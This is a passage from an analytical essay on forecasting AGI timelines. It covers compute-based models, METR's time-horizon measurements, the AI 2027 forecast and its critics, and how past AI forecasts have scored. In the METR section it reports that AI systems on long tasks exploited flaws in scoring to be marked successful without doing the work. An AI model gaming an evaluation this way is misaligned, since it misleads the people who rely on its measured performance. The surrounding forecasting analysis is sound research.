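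Agreement between models based on computing power is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of these models are now in the 2030s. But according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later model GATE both took their method for estimating the computation required from Bio Anchors. A mistake in that method would affect all three. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the main assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes as they come in.

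If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 per year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020, it has already passed the median for the human lifetime anchor. The next table shows when it would pass the medians for the other anchors. The last column assumes that spending stops growing at the start of 2028. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of only about 4 per year, based on Cotra's trend in hardware prices and Epoch AI's figure for algorithms.

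| Anchor | Passed if growth continues | Passed if spending stops growing in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2025 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short examples | 2029 | 2030 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2031 |
| Neural network, medium examples | 2031 | 2034 |
| Neural network, long examples | 2034 | 2038 |
| Evolution | 2038 | 2045 |

Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor without transformative AI following, but Cotra had given that anchor only a 5% weight. Passing the anchor with long examples without transformative AI would be much stronger evidence against the model, because she gave an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough.

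Spending probably can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and that its spending is quadrupling each year. If that growth continued, its spending would pass $300 billion a year, about 1% of American GDP, in early 2028. Cotra used 1% of GDP as the limit for a single training run, and Anthropic's total also covers experiments and serving its customers, so its largest run would reach that limit later. But no company can keep quadrupling its spending every year once that spending is a noticeable share of the economy, so the dates in the middle column are probably too early for the larger anchors.

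## Forecasts from measured capabilities

Forecasts based on computing power require a guess about how much computation is enough for AGI. Some forecasters avoid this guess by measuring what AI systems can do and extrapolating the trend to a level that would count as AGI, or as a step towards it such as fully automated programming.

Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI can complete. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

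### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes a person eight hours.

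METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It recorded over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no such times.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

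probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the system succeeds at 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

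*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the gap, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

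The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The newest measurements

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. Its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, and its 50% horizon was probably 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

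METR has few long tasks, and the best systems already succeed at most of the tasks it has. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The figures for how long tasks take humans are also more often guesses for the longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, because the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

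The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, that would distort the slope, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

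A statistical problem affects the slope as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the growth METR recorded as systems passed through this range may therefore reflect the choice of tasks. Outside this range, METR's assumption holds fairly well.

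METR's assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

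### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time needed to reach a target is

t = D × log₂(target ÷ current)

where D is the doubling time. A work-month is about 167 hours. Starting from 3.1 hours, an AI needs log₂(167 ÷ 3.1), or about 5.7, doublings to complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. That takes 40 months if each doubling takes seven months and 23 months if it takes four. A work-year of 2,000 hours needs 9.3 doublings, which take 65 or 37 months.

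More capable models have come out since May. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates what METR would have measured for the best of them by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. His estimate for 1 September 2026 is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, only 2.6 doublings short of a work-month.

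| Target at 80% success | Doubling time | From 3.1 hours in May 2026 | From 26.7 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | Seven months | September 2029 | March 2028 |
| Work-month | Four months | April 2028 | July 2027 |
| Work-year | Seven months | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| Work-year | Four months | June 2029 | September 2028 |

The last column deserves less trust. Going from 3.1 hours to 26.7 hours between May and September would require about three doublings, each taking less than six weeks. Progress may have been that fast, or the conversion could be wrong.

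The dates in the table range from 2027 to 2031 for two separate reasons. One is uncertainty about the trend, which more measurements will reduce. Counting from May, a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the forecast date for work-month tasks by 17 months.

The other difficulty is deciding what time horizon would count as AGI, and more measurements of the same kind won't settle that. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for any task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. But METR measures only software and research tasks, so a one-month horizon on its tests is a much weaker achievement. Requiring a work-year instead adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 to 25 months, to the forecast.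 Requiring the equivalent of a forty-year career, about 80,000 hours, gives a date of 2031 at the faster rate and 2034 at the slower one, counting from May.

### Task length and real work

METR warns against concluding that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's day of work. METR's test tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software on real changes to the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI's results fit its measured horizon only when the researchers used the contractors' times. Measured in an experienced employee's hours, the horizon would be two to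 four doublings shorter.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI can attempt such a task, test the result and try again for as long as its budget lasts.

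Naam draws the opposite lesson from data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His horizon estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when he matched the models, the ratios were still 33 and 41, or more than five doublings. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

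But an 80% horizon on real work can be very short for reasons unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of the requests that employees make are so vague or impossible that nobody could complete them. An AI would then have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and might fail to do so even on short tasks. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less data, is far ahead of both companies.

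Even a large constant gap between tests and real work would only delay the date. Starting from 12 minutes in September 2026, a work-month is 9.7 doublings away, so AI would reach it in 2029 if each doubling took four months and in 2032 if each took seven. Naam's finding about slower growth matters more, but it covers only a few months. Kwa and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their own tasks, rating each for "messiness" on 16 features, such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. The systems did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on less messy ones.

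### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how far trends like this can be trusted. They studied 53 technologies whose costs had fallen roughly exponentially, such as solar panels. For each one, they picked a past year, forecast later costs from the few years of data before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

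Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. A forecast can then be wrong in two ways. The random changes add up, contributing σ²τ to the expected squared error after τ years. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m years of data, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which contributes σ²τ²/m. Together these give

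expected squared error ≈ σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula fitted the historical errors well after Farmer and Lafond accounted for the fact that an unusual year tended to affect the next one too. This effect makes errors somewhat larger than the simple version of the formula suggests.

The same formula can be applied to time horizons. For illustration, suppose that the number of doublings in a year has a standard deviation of one. The next table gives the typical error, in doublings, for records of three lengths.

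| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 7 years of data | 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

METR's record covers about seven years. A forecast five years ahead would typically be wrong by 2.9 doublings, so the true horizon could easily be eight times longer or shorter than predicted. At seven months per doubling, the predicted date would be off by about 20 months. The length of the record hardly matters for forecasts of the next year or so. For forecasts more than about seven years ahead, most of the error comes from misestimating the drift, or average growth rate.

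Forecasters would do much better with forty years of data on AI agents, but nobody has that much. A forecaster who believes the trend changed in 2024 has even less usable data, because only the measurements since then reflect the new trend.

These errors are also a best case, because the formula assumes that the average growth rate never changes. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend to estimate when AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success, and got an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They similarly warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and the difference between their tasks and real ones.

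### The faster trend after 2024

The trend did change, and Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was well above the line fitted to earlier models. They wrote that a one-month horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026 if progress continued at the 2024–2025 rate. They had little confidence in this faster rate because they had estimated it from only seven models.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By October 2026, according to Metavert, METR's figure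 for the recent models was 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, and one of 129 days multiplies it by 7.1. The whole-period figure alone doesn't show this change because it includes the slow early years.

Greenblatt's own extrapolation shows how much difference this makes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Reaching a work-month from there takes 8.6 doublings. Greenblatt assumed 170 days per doubling, which gives four years, or about August 2029, according to Redwood Research's copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Repeating his calculation in May 2026, from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, gives January 2029 with the same doubling time and May 2028 with a doubling time of 129 days. The forecast therefore moved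 15 months earlier in nine months, about half because the horizon had grown faster than he assumed and half because the new forecast uses a shorter doubling time.

Forecasters who weren't sure which trend would hold often chose a number in between. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the faster trend continued, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be above 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. Todd reports that many of his forecasts were also about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that they were too slow.

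At 207 days per doubling, the trend reaches a work-month 39 months after May 2026, and at 129 days it does so after 24 months. Someone who finds the two trends equally likely should expect a date near one or the other. The midpoint of 32 months is a poor summary of this doubt unless a rate between the two is also plausible.

Nobody knows whether the faster trend will last. Since 2024, developers have spent far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. This training works especially well on tasks that a computer can check. If the extra spending caused the acceleration, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. AI that automates research would counteract that slowdown.

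### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The original forecast behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that the trend would keep accelerating. It predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. The other predicted when AI would reach the top score on a benchmark of research engineering, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the real job. Both allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

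In a large share of the simulations that extended the time horizon, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. This makes a big difference. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

which never exceeds 10D, however large n is. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

| Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each is 10% shorter |
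|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 135 | 43 |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, argues that the forecasters gave little justification for this curve and that it largely determined the answer. In the table, starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, which requires 20 doublings instead of 10, adds only 11 months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on the measurements of current AI capabilities that are supposed to be its basis.

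Titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, earlier doublings must have taken longer. Assuming the latest doubling took about five months, tracing the curve back from o3's 110 minutes puts GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2016, three years before GPT-2 existed. He also pointed out that a graph the group had circulated showed a curve that the model didn't use.

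Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the corrections and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that fully matches them would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. Each doubling may also require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. An AI that can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills it needs for a two-year one, while going from one minute to two might require new ones.

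This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point before AGI. It doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025, or that each doubling would be 10% shorter rather than 2%. At 2%, the limit is 50D, or almost 19 years, instead of less than four.

The forecasters disagreed. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025). Lifland's median was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes that nobody had found yet. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

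The accelerating curve in the published graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, which seemed to count against the curve. AI missed the four-hour mark but reached 3.1 hours by the following spring. That is closer to the accelerating curve than to steady doubling every seven months, which would have given only about an hour.

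### How the dates moved in 2026

In December 2025, the group replaced the model with one that simulates how automated coding and research feed back into AI progress. The group still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" needs. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

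In August the AI Futures Project conceded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. It is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can lead to very different dates. The group therefore added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

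The group prefers uplift because its target is easier to estimate. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, so

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

or about May 2028. But the present value is much harder to measure than a time horizon. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 gives 13 months instead of 21, and starting from 1.04 gives 44.

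All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged they might have been biased, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his numbers.

The forecasts changed again less than three months later, after METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the main result in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A combined score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, 1.9 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone makes progress

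1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues checked this against the forecasts they had made in August. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then calculated new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research skill, uplift and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept their old model but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, and the median of the remaining ones was February 2027. This date is the earliest and probably the least reliable, because the model had given METR's estimate a probability of under 4%. Its structure may therefore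 be wrong, and the few simulations that matched have the same structure. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

The new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate of 1.9, which had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the figure were 1.1 and the share were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%, and the August forecasts would have needed no correction in that direction. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

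## How dated forecasts about AI have scored since 2016

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many narrower forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2016. Most of the recent ones underestimated what AI would be able to do. Some leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake and predicted advances that didn't happen by the dates they gave.

### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

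Besides HLMI, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared the median forecast dates with what had happened.

The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well. By Alexander's count, six milestones arrived earlier than the median date and six later. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write the history essay in 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. AI had not beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would by then.

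In the 2022 survey, 738 researchers answered the same questions, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before the median forecast date and none arrived after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

The score of nine to nil is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and so Alexander could not have found any prediction too early in 2023. The eight surprises are better evidence. If each of 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of arriving by then, at most about three would be expected to arrive.

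AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. For instance, an AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone in the 2022 survey was 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI had already done. That assumption can't explain their answers about five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT reached three months after the survey ended.

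Alexander thinks many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. His tables of median dates support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. If someone always answers "about six years" for a fairly hard task, and AI learns to do it in 2022 or 2023, their 2016 answer will be close to correct, but their 2022 answer will be five or six years too late.

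The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks AI would manage first. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. Their worst error was about when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, which the 2016 group expected in 2066 and the 2022 group in 2037. Todd notes that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

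Alexander calls his grading hard and subjective, and it isn't fully consistent. He counts two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but not when scoring the 2022 one. This inconsistency affects how many milestones from the 2016 survey count as early or late, but not the researchers' failure to anticipate ChatGPT.

### The 2022 tournament

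Superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
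|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives between 2.2 and 3.7 for each question. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to

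2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

so the results would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who failed to expect that improvement would naturally miss all four. The evidence is therefore stronger than a single question would provide, but much weaker than 65 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. They expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was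 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. The AI experts may have been right because they knew more about AI, or because specialists are often optimistic about their own field and in this case the optimism happened to be correct.

### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Many were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median predictions with what happened.

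| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
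| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of benchmarks, with misses in both directions. A group that expected very fast progress saw roughly the progress it expected.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was several months out of date. Respondents also underestimated growth. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

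The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.26

or slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but this is a reminder that accuracy on benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy on what the models can do in the world.

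### Recent forecasts by the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel did worse than the AI Digest's respondents on some similar questions. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared its forecasts and his own with what happened up to October 2026.

Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to his 2030 figure more than three years early.

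On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert surveyed predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Before that, no model had solved more than one, but the top four had solved three different problems between them, so a forecaster who looked at their results together would have been less surprised.

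The panel's latest forecasts, from April and May 2026, included one for METR's 80% time horizon, where the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR announced a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours.

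AI companies' revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected in 2026. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This was fairly easy to forecast, since national economies usually change slowly and someone who knew nothing about AI would have predicted the same. People who expected slow progress were wrong about AI's abilities and its developers' revenue but right, so far, about the wider economy.

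### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score than most scenarios because it gives figures for particular months. Its creators compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, in the scenario the leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

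AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the forecast of 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

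The 65% depends on how the measures are combined. Averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of those 15 were about computing power, which the group didn't want to dominate the result. The choice matters for the date. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace gives:

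| Pace | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

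In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's study of Anthropic is right, AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this had been one of the measures furthest behind. Both the February and November assessments depend on rough estimates, since nobody can directly observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

### Deadlines that AI company leaders set

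Dario Amodei set the most disputed deadline. In March 2025, the Anthropic chief executive said AI would be writing "90% of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code". Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces the remarks from Business Insider, which interpreted them as referring to software in general.

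The six months ended in September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the prediction charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. Amodei had told an interviewer that it had come true there, but seven months after he made the prediction, Redwood Research believed it hadn't.

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction that AI would write 90% of code as "False in the relevant sense", because the number of lines AI writes isn't a relevant measure. An AI could write 90% of a program's lines while a person makes most of the difficult decisions, so the prediction could be literally correct and still mislead readers about how much of the work AI had taken over.

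Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for at least two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. A year after Amodei's original remarks, Daring Fireball concluded that his only error was oversimplifying.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, he probably missed the first deadline and met the second. If he meant all software, one company's figures aren't enough to judge either prediction. The second prediction is hard to prove wrong either way, because Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing nearly all code. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a new range of six to twelve months, ending in January 2027, for AI to handle most of the work of software engineers.

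Elon Musk's record is worse. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor marks this as mostly false. In 2025 Musk predicted that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "next year for sure". AI did not meet this definition in 2025, and with less than a month of 2026 left, it still can't do some things that ordinary people can.

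Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is still open. The company described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction checkable and argued that it was unlikely to come true on time. One item on Amodei's fuller list of abilities, proving unsolved theorems, has clearly been achieved. Another, writing extremely good novels, is much harder to judge.

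The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. In METR's May measurements, the best model could do tasks twice that long with 50% success, but only three-hour tasks with 80% success. Schrittwieser's prediction didn't specify a success rate, so it was right at 50% and wrong at 80%.

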